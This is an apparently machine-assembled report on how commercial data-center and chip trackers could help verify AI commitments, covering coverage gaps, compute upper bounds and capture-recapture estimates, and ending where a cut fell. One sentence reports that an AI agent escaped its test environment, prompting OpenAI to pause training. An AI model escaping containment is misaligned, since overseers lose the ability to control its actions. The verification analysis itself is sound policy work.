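# Private market intelligence firms as unofficial verifiers of AI development

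## What market trackers sell and what verification requires

Market trackers are firms that sell regularly updated estimates of where companies are building AI data centers, how much electricity each site will have, and which chips will go inside. Investors, chipmakers and cloud companies buy these estimates to plan spending and watch competitors. The firms work largely site by site, using building permits, property records, utility filings and satellite photographs, most of which anyone can obtain or buy. Analysts call this work open-source intelligence (OSINT).

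The estimates could also interest governments. The largest AI models run on many thousands of specialized chips, in buildings that can need as much power as a mid-sized city. A government checking whether a company or another state was keeping a voluntary or binding commitment about large-scale AI would have to look at many of the sites that investors already pay to have watched. But the trackers designed their products for investors and buyers, and a verifier needs several things that an investor can do without.

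### The firms and their customers

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, sells one of the widest records of data center capacity. Its *Datacenter Industry Model*, an Excel workbook updated quarterly, gives past, present and forecast capacity from 2017 to 2032 for more than 6,000 facilities, by the firm's own count; an earlier version of the product page gave 5,000. The analysts track each site through county land records, permits and satellite images of groundworks, then work out its design capacity from the generator yards and cooling plant. They use utility filings and public-records requests to learn when power arrives, and they check the finished site against chip shipments. The firm also offers to name the customer for each megawatt and to split OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity in each building between training and everyday use. Its buyers include investors, chip and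 equipment vendors, and the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run the largest clouds.

Construction monitors address the narrower question of whether building has started. SynMax uses satellites to check proposed power plants, gas export terminals and data centers in the United States every week. It markets the results to energy traders and investors, whose forecasts suffer when construction never starts on a plant listed in official filings. SynMax gives each data center it monitors a status of "none", "identified", "confirmed" or "completed". It has also added projects from another data firm, IIR. It does not monitor some of these, because satellites cannot see them or because their start dates are after 2030.

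Climate and energy researchers began studying data centers because of the electricity these facilities need. Sightline Climate (2026), which sells research on energy and infrastructure, issues a quarterly outlook on data centers larger than 50 megawatts (MW). In *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) reported that the firm's database held 777 such projects announced since 2024, totaling 190 gigawatts (GW), and listed utilities, hyperscalers, lenders and equipment makers among the firm's clients. Cleanview, a smaller firm, tracks data centers and power projects. In *Bypassing the Grid*, its chief executive, Michael Thomas, identified 59 American data centers whose developers plan to build their own power plants, about 90 GW in all. His team read hundreds of permits and company filings, then checked progress on satellite images. Air-quality permits were especially useful because they often list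 the exact turbine models that press releases leave out.

TechInsights engineers take finished chips apart to learn how they were made and who made them. According to *Spotlight*, a profile by Oakley Capital, an investor in TechInsights, many of the leading chipmakers subscribe to compare technology and to gather evidence for patent disputes. TechInsights also sells market forecasts. *TechInsights Wiki* (Nenni, 2023) also lists investors and government agencies as clients.

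Corporate-records firms trace who owns and supplies whom. Strider, based in Utah, searches company registries, trade records and foreign-language filings for ties to hostile states. An April 2026 Bloomberg profile, which the firm republished, lists the US Air Force, NATO and several state governments as customers. Strider offers to help AI and chip companies guard against the diversion of restricted chips and the evasion of export controls. A competitor, Sayari, advertises more than 11.7 billion records. It also advertises a timestamped trail of sources for every investigation, ready for US export-control officials to inspect, which is closer to legal evidence than a forecast spreadsheet is.

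Many of these products rely on images from a small group of suppliers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists Airbus, Planet and Vantor as common sources of paid images, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. SynMax has built products on Planet's daily images, according to Asian Surveying & Mapping. Cleanview uses images from Airbus. SatVu sells thermal images, which record heat instead of light and might show whether a finished building is running. It launched its second satellite in March 2026. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Vantor, for example, offers data center monitoring directly to finance teams, builders, operators and utilities, as described in its *Gain Greater Visibility Into Data Center Development With Spatial Intelligence* (2026).

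Outsiders can see how such estimates are made mainly because Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does similar work in public. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced its database with 13 large American sites, and the database has since grown to 96. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute finds a site through news, images or earlier research, studies its permits and photographs, then uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost from the visible equipment. Anyone may download and reuse the data under the terms in Epoch AI's *Overview*. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, told 404 Media in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders already have plenty of proprietary data and most other people do not. However, the Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI publishes its calculations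 without detailed guidance on how to read the images.

### Units of measurement

A megawatt figure for a data center is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. Epoch AI distinguishes the power available to the AI chips alone, to whole servers, to all IT equipment (IT power), and to the entire facility, including cooling and other overhead (facility power). Across the 96 sites in its data, it estimates 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity, called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), is therefore about 1.3.

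The overhead assumed when converting total facility power to IT power can determine whether a company appears to have kept a promise. Suppose a company promises to hold a campus to 500 MW of IT power, and a tracker estimates total facility power at 650 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.3, or 30 percent overhead, the campus is exactly at the limit. But overhead varies between sites, and Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 50 percent. The campus could therefore have anywhere from about 433 MW of IT power, well within the limit, to about 542 MW, which would break the promise.

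The trackers' totals can't be compared directly because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis counts IT power, while Thomas's 90 GW is the output of power plants that developers plan to build beside their data centers. All of these totals are also capacities, and Epoch AI estimates that a site's average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of its capacity.

Newer chips do more work than older ones, so computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead of number of chips. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100, an Nvidia chip, so 100,000 chips that are each two and a half times as fast count as 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI compares chips by how many operations per second they perform on 8-bit numbers, a short format common in AI. Chips differ in how much speed they gain from short formats, so a commitment that set a limit in H100-equivalents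 would have to name the format to avoid disputes about it.

### Monitoring and verification

SynMax tells clients that they can "verify developer claims independently", and Epoch AI has described its own use of satellite images in similar words. Arms control specialists use "verification" more strictly. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as a judgment, made at the political level, about whether a party is complying. He concedes that popular usage conflates the two.

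The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for US legislators, divides a verification system into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. For the 500 MW promise, the language defines what counts as a campus and as a megawatt. Monitoring gathers the photographs and permits, and analysis turns rows of cooling units into an estimate. In evaluation, someone with authority decides whether an estimate of 542 MW, given its uncertainty, means the promise was broken. Resolution covers what follows, from a private question to a penalty. Market trackers sell monitoring and analysis. They can suggest better language, but evaluation and resolution belong to whoever accepted or oversees the commitment.

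Ifft explains that under the bilateral nuclear treaties, even official inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the final judgment may need information they never saw. Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, similarly says that his firm supplies "risk signals" and leaves the conclusions to its customers.

States have traditionally monitored each other with national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and signals collection, used without the other side's help. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building new land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that each side checked the other by these means alone. In most of the bilateral treaties, the parties also promised not to obstruct each other's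 technical means, for instance by hiding what they had built. A commercial satellite company also watches from outside, and can sell to states that have no satellites, but it lacks this legal protection. A data center developer who has made no such promise is free to put the cooling equipment under a roof.

Later agreements added declarations, in which a party states what it has and others check. A country under nuclear safeguards, for example, reports its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit and take measurements. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish a declaration's correctness from its completeness. Inspectors can establish correctness by visiting the listed sites. Completeness means that nothing is missing from the list, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991 showed how poorly a system centered on declared sites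 could establish it.

The same division appears in work on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing, including hidden data centers. It proposes six main layers of verification, ranging from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs and national intelligence. Satellite images and open-source information appear only as less robust supplements. That ranking is fair for rules about what happens inside a data center, because satellite images can't show whether a site is following them. Trackers are more useful for checking whether a declaration is complete. If a tracker has recorded a large site that the owner's government left out of its declaration, an inspector can ask about that specific site.

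### What a verifier needs

Coverage is the share of all relevant sites or chips that a tracker has in its records, and the advertised counts do not reveal it. SemiAnalysis's 6,000 facilities, Sightline Climate's 777 and Epoch AI's 96 reflect different size limits, dates and purposes, and none of them is a percentage of a known total. Scope also changes as products change. Between the two versions of the SemiAnalysis page, the number of facilities rose by a thousand, while the number of smaller AI cloud companies tracked site by site went from "100+" to "20+". Investors can tolerate gaps because a missing mid-sized site rarely moves a market, but for a verifier that site may be the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that satellites can spot construction but are unlikely to tell an AI data center from an ordinary one, so a tracker may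 record a site but misclassify it. Until a verifier knows the coverage, it can use a sighting to support an accusation but cannot treat the absence of a record as evidence of compliance.

The verifier must also know how far wrong an estimate is likely to be, and in which direction. SynMax's customers can make money from pictures that are only somewhat fresher than federal data, which the firm describes as three to six months stale. But an official who accuses a company of exceeding 500 MW needs a margin of error worked out beforehand, ideally by someone other than the seller. That margin can be estimated by saving dated, unaltered copies of a tracker's forecasts, called vintages, and comparing them with what later happened. A SemiAnalysis subscriber could save every quarterly workbook, and anyone could save Epoch AI's free downloads.

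Trackers may not be independent of the companies they track or of each other. SemiAnalysis and Sightline Climate sell to hyperscalers, which a commitment would bind. Cleanview and Epoch AI both rely on Airbus images, and SynMax takes entries from IIR. Agreement between two trackers is weaker evidence if both used the same photograph or copied the same project list, so a verifier would need to know where each figure came from before treating one firm's estimate as confirmation of another's.

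Finally, someone must be able to act on a finding. In 2023 Utah banned land purchases by buyers from China and several other countries, and state investigators later used Strider's platform to look into a motorsports park within sight of a US Army ammunition depot. They traced the owner to entities with ties to the Chinese government and military, and by April 2026 the park had a new, American owner. The records mattered because Utah already had a rule, an office responsible for it and a remedy.

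Nuclear treaties usually sent such findings to a commission, where the parties could raise doubts in private. Mayhew and colleagues blame the 2019 collapse of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in large part on the parties' failure to make full use of their commission. They advise governments to raise concerns early and, where possible, confidentially, because positions harden once a dispute is public. Trackers would find this advice hard to follow, because a firm that notices an unexpected building earns its fee by telling all its subscribers at once, and the company under suspicion may be one of them.

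## Which AI commitments can be checked from outside

Most AI commitments concern models, safety tests, staff or quantities of computation, and few mention anything that would appear on a building permit or a satellite image. To use market trackers, a verifier must first restate the commitment in terms of buildings, power or chips, usually by asking what a party would need to break it. For example, a company that secretly trained a very large model would need thousands of chips running for weeks in a building with a large electricity supply and cooling equipment.

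A violation requires all of these things, but they do not prove one, because a company that only runs chatbots for its customers needs the same buildings and chips. A verifier who is confident that a party neither owns nor rents enough chips for a forbidden training run can also be confident that the run has not happened. Finding that the party does have enough chips shows only that a violation is possible. Restating a commitment in terms of an observable sign therefore works best when few innocent activities produce that sign and when it would be difficult to break the commitment without producing it.

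### Safety teams and auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, and an internal team to make sure those controls work. Each also promises to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

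The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, and each company "aims" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

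Of these promises, only the roadmap requires a public announcement. A company could hire an auditor quietly, although most would probably want the credit. Outsiders might learn of the hiring from a press release, a job posting or a statement to shareholders. A corporate-records firm such as Sayari could then check whether the auditor has ownership ties to the company it audits, which bears on the auditor's independence. The promise about the board meeting is so loosely worded that a company could miss the date and still say it had aimed to meet it. Checking whether the safety controls work requires access to the models, and records of data centers don't help.

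### Construction bans and chip exports

A local data center moratorium is much easier to check because it concerns land and buildings. A town or county stops approving or building new data centers, usually for a fixed period. Permit records show whether officials approved a project, and satellite images show whether anyone broke ground. SynMax already collects this kind of evidence for its clients.

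Disputes are more likely to come from the wording of a moratorium, which may or may not cover extensions to existing buildings or projects that already had permits. Operators can also replace old chips with faster ones inside a finished building. A town worried about noise and water might not mind, but anyone treating the moratorium as a limit on AI would miss the added computing capacity.

Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to particular countries and buyers. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was controlling exports of high-end AI chips to over a dozen countries. To judge a shipment, a verifier needs to know the chip's model, where it went, who uses it there and whether the exporter had any license it needed. TechInsights can identify a chip by taking it apart, and trade records may show its route. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*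 (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in a region's AI chip imports, far beyond what its declared data centers could use. They also list ways around this check, including making chips locally and relying on older ones.

The final user of the chips is harder to identify. A shell company can hide the buyer, and a customer in a restricted country can rent chips abroad over the internet, so no hardware crosses the border. Governments have some experience with this problem. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, a State Department program that checks sales of American defense equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Commercial trade records could help officials decide which deliveries to check, but officials would still have to locate the chips in person.

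### Limits on capability

A limit on what AI models can do is the hardest kind of commitment to restate in terms that outsiders can check. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

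They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure, the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own private code after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

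Outsiders and competitors therefore can't repeat the test. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same pretraining score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. So a company could comply with a perplexity limit and still make its models considerably more capable. In his post, Kaplan raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

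Trackers could estimate how many chips each company has, but they could infer little about its perplexity scores from that, because some companies get more from the same chips than others do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing AI. The commenter argues that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power. This is a good argument for measuring progress by perplexity, but it also means that some progress requires no new buildings or chips for trackers to count.

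Even a complete halt to training might not be visible. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped its test environment. A pause could in principle show up in thermal images or power data, because idle chips use less electricity. But a company can give the chips to another project or to paying customers, and the site would look as busy as before.

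### A draft treaty on training

The most detailed of these proposals is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

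The draft treaty limits the total computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover models trained with far less computation than the largest ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have prohibited both.

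A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They fit in two servers that draw roughly 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building could supply. Sightline Climate's quarterly outlook covers data centers above 50 megawatts, some 2,500 times as much power, and satellite images would not reveal two servers in an office. The coalition would instead have to find small groups of chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work and tips from insiders. Scher and colleagues include open-source intelligence, power monitoring and inspections among their methods for locating chips.

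The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because they can make models more capable without more computation. Outsiders can't tell what a researcher is studying by looking at buildings and power supplies, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this restriction.

| Commitment | Visible sign | Best commercial source | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
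| White House Accord: safety teams, auditors, board committees | Announcements, job postings, company filings | Sayari, for an auditor's ownership ties | Whether the safety controls work |
| Local data center moratorium | New permits, groundworks | SynMax or Cleanview | Faster chips in existing buildings |
| Chip export controls | Shipments, unexplained rises in imports | Sayari or Strider for trade and ownership records; TechInsights for identifying chips | Final users, rental over the internet |
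| Limit on perplexity | None | None | The score, the test material and any later training |
| Draft treaty: no training above 10^24 FLOP | Enough chips and power for such a run | SemiAnalysis, for capacity by site and customer | What the chips compute |
| Draft treaty: no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities | Chip sales, large undeclared sites | SemiAnalysis for sites; Sayari for buyers | Small groups of chips in ordinary buildings |

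### An upper bound on training

Data centers are visible because they are large, need permits and release heat outdoors. AI chips are much smaller, but few companies can make them, and their sale and shipment leave records. Computation is harder to observe because it happens inside the chips. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, with little change outside the building. Power readings might help tell these uses apart, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as difficult if the operator is a state trying to deceive the verifier.

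An outsider can still calculate the most training that a group of chips could have done:

**maximum computation = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time**

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a tracker estimates that a site has held 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization when they estimate the cost of training runs. With that figure, the site could have performed

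100,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is about 780 times the draft treaty's limit. The operator could have broken the ban in under three hours or spent the whole 90 days serving customers, so the estimate is a reason to inspect the site but not enough to support an accusation.

The same assumptions show how long different numbers of chips would need to reach a given threshold:

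| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | about 2,000 years |
| 5,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |

Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach the banned level, so the treaty's limit on unmonitored chips supports the ban fairly well. It does much less to support the approval rule, because the same chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in a week without anyone's permission.

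If the threshold is low, the calculation can rule out crossing it only for tiny sites. To be sure that a site had stayed below 10^24 FLOP for 90 days, a verifier would have to know that it held fewer than about 130 H100-equivalents, which would fit in 16 or 17 servers. Trackers don't work at that scale. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would suit them better, since the 100,000-chip site would still be below it after 90 days.

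Even then, the result would depend on the estimates. If the site held 130,000 H100-equivalents, 30 percent more than the tracker thought, it could pass 10^27 FLOP within the 90 days. The calculation also assumes 50 percent utilization, based on ordinary practice. A strict upper bound has to assume 100 percent, which doubles the original total to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and puts the site over the limit. A treaty would need to specify the utilization figure in advance. The total also depends on the number format, since an H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers.

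Developers can also split a training run among several data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. On the assumptions above, 26 such groups could reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The verifier would therefore have to add up the computing capacity at every site a party owns or rents, and would underestimate the total if the tracker's records missed any site.

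Inspectors could narrow the range with what the same report calls compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. In the 90-day example, a run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 278,000 of the site's 216 million chip-hours, or 0.13 percent, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99.9 percent of the site's activity to rule one out. An independent estimate of the total number of chips would help, because an operator could freely use any chips it left off the register.

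### Satellite images among other methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, most of which would give verifiers closer access to the computation. They include security features inside chips and two kinds of device attached to the chips: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but they may fail if the insiders are few and loyal. The technical layers could reveal more, though a determined state could probably evade them until researchers solve a long list of engineering problems.

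Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open sources below all six layers, but they were considering a state that uses thousands of chips for months and is determined to hide what it does with them. A town enforcing a moratorium has a much simpler problem, and satellite images and permits may be all the evidence it needs.

Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about images. They sort ten verification methods by how much cooperation each requires, and place satellite and other remote sensing among the five that a country can use without the suspect's consent. They think commercial images could be sharp enough to identify specialized cooling units, and infrared images could expose a hidden data center by its heat. But they describe countermeasures, such as building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water, or putting the data center inside a power plant to disguise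 its electricity use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that satellites probably can't tell an AI data center from an ordinary one, and recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate, and they come from a narrow supply chain. Cooling units and heat are good evidence that a building uses a lot of power, but ordinary cloud servers also run hot. To learn whether the servers contain AI chips, a verifier would need other evidence, such as shipping records or the name of the tenant.

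Wasil and colleagues expect that even inspectors looking for a forbidden training run inside a data center would probably need rules requiring chips to log their activity. Treaty drafters can avoid part of this problem by adding a duty that is easier to observe, such as declaring every data center above a certain power capacity. An undeclared site above that capacity would then violate the treaty regardless of what its chips were doing.

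## Finding data centers and estimating how many are missed

A verifier can challenge a declaration that omits a site only if it learns of the site from another source. Trackers usually narrow the search area with cheaper written sources and buy sharp satellite images last, because those images cost at least $15 per square kilometer. One pass over a county of 2,000 square kilometers would cost $30,000 or more, and most of the images would show fields and houses.

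### From a news story to a building

Epoch AI learns of data centers from company announcements, news reports, social media and other organizations' databases. The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's sites in Mississippi, and the data firm Aterio had reported another site, Goodnight, before Epoch AI studied it. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. Anyone can start from public directories such as Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, although the Federation of American Scientists warns that their completeness and accuracy vary.

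Permit databases can reveal the address of a rumored data center. Many American local governments publish permits online, and a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. Even developers who avoid publicity have to apply, and the application may give the owner, the address, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. But some local governments publish much less than others, and rules differ even more between countries.

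If the documents name only a town or county, analysts can search it on wide-area satellite images. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free, frequent images with pixels ten meters across, which is sharp enough to show cleared land and large new buildings but too coarse to show a cooling unit. Google Earth's images are sharper but may be older.

Epoch AI found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in the county. Its researchers searched images of a large part of the county and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Closer images showed buildings that could be data centers, and the researchers confirmed this by comparing them with a similar Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They knew the county and the owner, and Amazon reuses its designs, which are advantages a verifier might lack.

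In the last step, analysts use close images to separate data centers from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI looks for three features together:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators:** rows of plain rectangular units beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a gray slab with electrical equipment and cables on top.

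A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its report recommends images with pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller to identify these features, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters to count fans.

Each of these features can mislead an analyst. A substation may serve a neighboring factory. In China a plain building often covers the substation, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates the equipment may also be indoors. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst who relied on fans alone would miss it. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

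### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they objected that images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much electricity they use. Most proposed limits on AI would regulate these things.

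The federation's report, written by a trained imagery analyst, acknowledges that cameras cannot see chips through a roof, but says images still provide an independent check on visible equipment and construction progress and support broad estimates of capacity. This answers the objection for sites that are already known, but the report largely supports the skeptics on finding new ones. It says images are poorly suited to identifying data centers "from scratch", because even very large ones may look too generic, and it describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Software would need many labeled images to learn from and would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

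A later study of a site in China suggests that images can sometimes reveal more about a building's contents than the skeptics allowed. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Huawei's documents supported the view that much of the rest of the campus was for AI.

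This is better evidence than the general warning that satellites can't tell AI data centers from ordinary ones, but it is still an inference from cooling. It depended on having similar buildings side by side and documents about the servers, so an isolated building with an unknown tenant would be harder to classify.

### Epoch AI's estimate of its coverage

A tracker can estimate how much it has missed by comparing the computing capacity it has found with an estimate of the capacity of all AI chips sold. Epoch AI adds up the capacity of the sites in its database and divides by the worldwide total from its separate database of chip sales. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its own database of sites covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

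The interval is wide partly because both numbers in the fraction are estimates. Epoch AI rarely knows exactly which chips a building holds, and the sales total relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips are at a site, it infers them from data on which companies own which chips, so a mistake in those data could affect both the site's estimate and the total.

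Coverage rose from 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media, to 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The database has since grown to 99 sites, but coverage has risen by only two percentage points. Newly delivered chips keep increasing the total, and the largest sites are usually found first.

At 79 percent coverage, the favorable end of the interval, the database would still miss 21 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The Decoder reported a worldwide total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and 21 percent of that older total is about 3.2 million. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site Epoch AI knows of, has about 1.5 million. The missed chips could fill two more sites of that size, although most are probably spread over many ordinary data centers.

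Epoch AI deliberately leaves out much of the missing capacity. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) sets the threshold for inclusion at roughly 100 MW of IT power at full size, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI also excludes most sites that opened before 2024 and planned sites where construction has not started. The 46 percent therefore does not measure how well its researchers find the sites they look for. Coverage may be much higher than that for new American sites above 100 MW and much lower for older or foreign sites. A verifier would need a separate figure for the country and type of site that a commitment covers.

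A simple calculation shows how little a clean search proves at this level of coverage. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country has one large undeclared site, and that a tracker would have recorded such a site 46 percent of the time. The tracker's list contains nothing beyond the country's declaration. The chance of an undeclared site then falls from 10 percent to about 5.7 percent:

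(0.10 × 0.54) ÷ (0.10 × 0.54 + 0.90) ≈ 0.057.

With 30 percent coverage, the chance would be about 7.2 percent, and with 79 percent coverage, about 2.3 percent. To bring the chance down to 1 percent, the tracker would need to record about 91 percent of such sites. These results are too optimistic if the government is hiding the site, because a tracker is less likely to find a hidden site than an average one.

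### Estimating what two trackers both missed

A verifier with two trackers' lists can estimate the number of missing sites from the overlap. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose tracker A lists 120 sites, tracker B lists 100, and 80 sites appear on both lists. B has found 80 of A's 120 sites, or two-thirds. If B also found two-thirds of all the sites that exist, its 100 sites imply a total of 150:

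**estimated total = (sites on A × sites on B) ÷ sites on both = (120 × 100) ÷ 80 = 150**

Together the lists contain 140 different sites (120 + 100 − 80), so about 10 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that tracker B is no more likely to find a site if tracker A has found it. In practice, trackers read the same newspapers and permit databases and buy images from the same few suppliers. Both easily find a site with a press release and a protest group, and both struggle to find one that has had little publicity. Shared sources make their lists overlap heavily even if neither searched thoroughly, so the formula underestimates how many sites both missed.

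Suppose there are really 175 sites, of which 100 are well publicized and 75 are not. Both trackers do well on the first group and poorly on the second:

| Group | Actual sites | On A's list | On B's list | On both lists | On neither list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Well publicized | 100 | 90 | 80 | 72 | 2 |
| Little publicized | 75 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 33 |
| Total | 175 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 35 |

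The verifier sees the same counts as before (120, 100 and 80) and again estimates that 10 sites are missing, but the true number is 35. Of those, 33 have received little publicity, as a party breaking its commitment would want for its own site.

If the verifier can sort the sites by publicity, it can apply the formula to each group separately. That gives (90 × 80) ÷ 72 = 100 and (30 × 20) ÷ 8 = 75, the correct totals. But this works only because each tracker found some of the quiet sites. If there were another 20 sites that neither tracker could find, the lists would be the same, so no calculation from them could reveal the missing sites.

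Some trackers copy entries from other databases, which causes a similar error. If B copied 20 of the 80 shared entries from A, the verifier should remove them from B's list before doing the calculation. B then has 80 sites it found itself, 60 of which A also found, and the estimated total rises to (120 × 80) ÷ 60 = 160. The estimated number of sites on neither list doubles from 10 to 20. But trackers may not want to disclose which entries they copied.

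Errors can also make the estimate too high. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same operator or hardware owner, while another tracker might list each building separately or under a developer's name. If the verifier failed to match 10 of the 80 shared sites, the estimate would rise to about 171. Lists from two trackers that specialize in different countries would also have little overlap, however thorough each was. Before using the formula, the verifier should define what counts as a site and compare lists that cover sites in the same region and size range.

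### Public records in China

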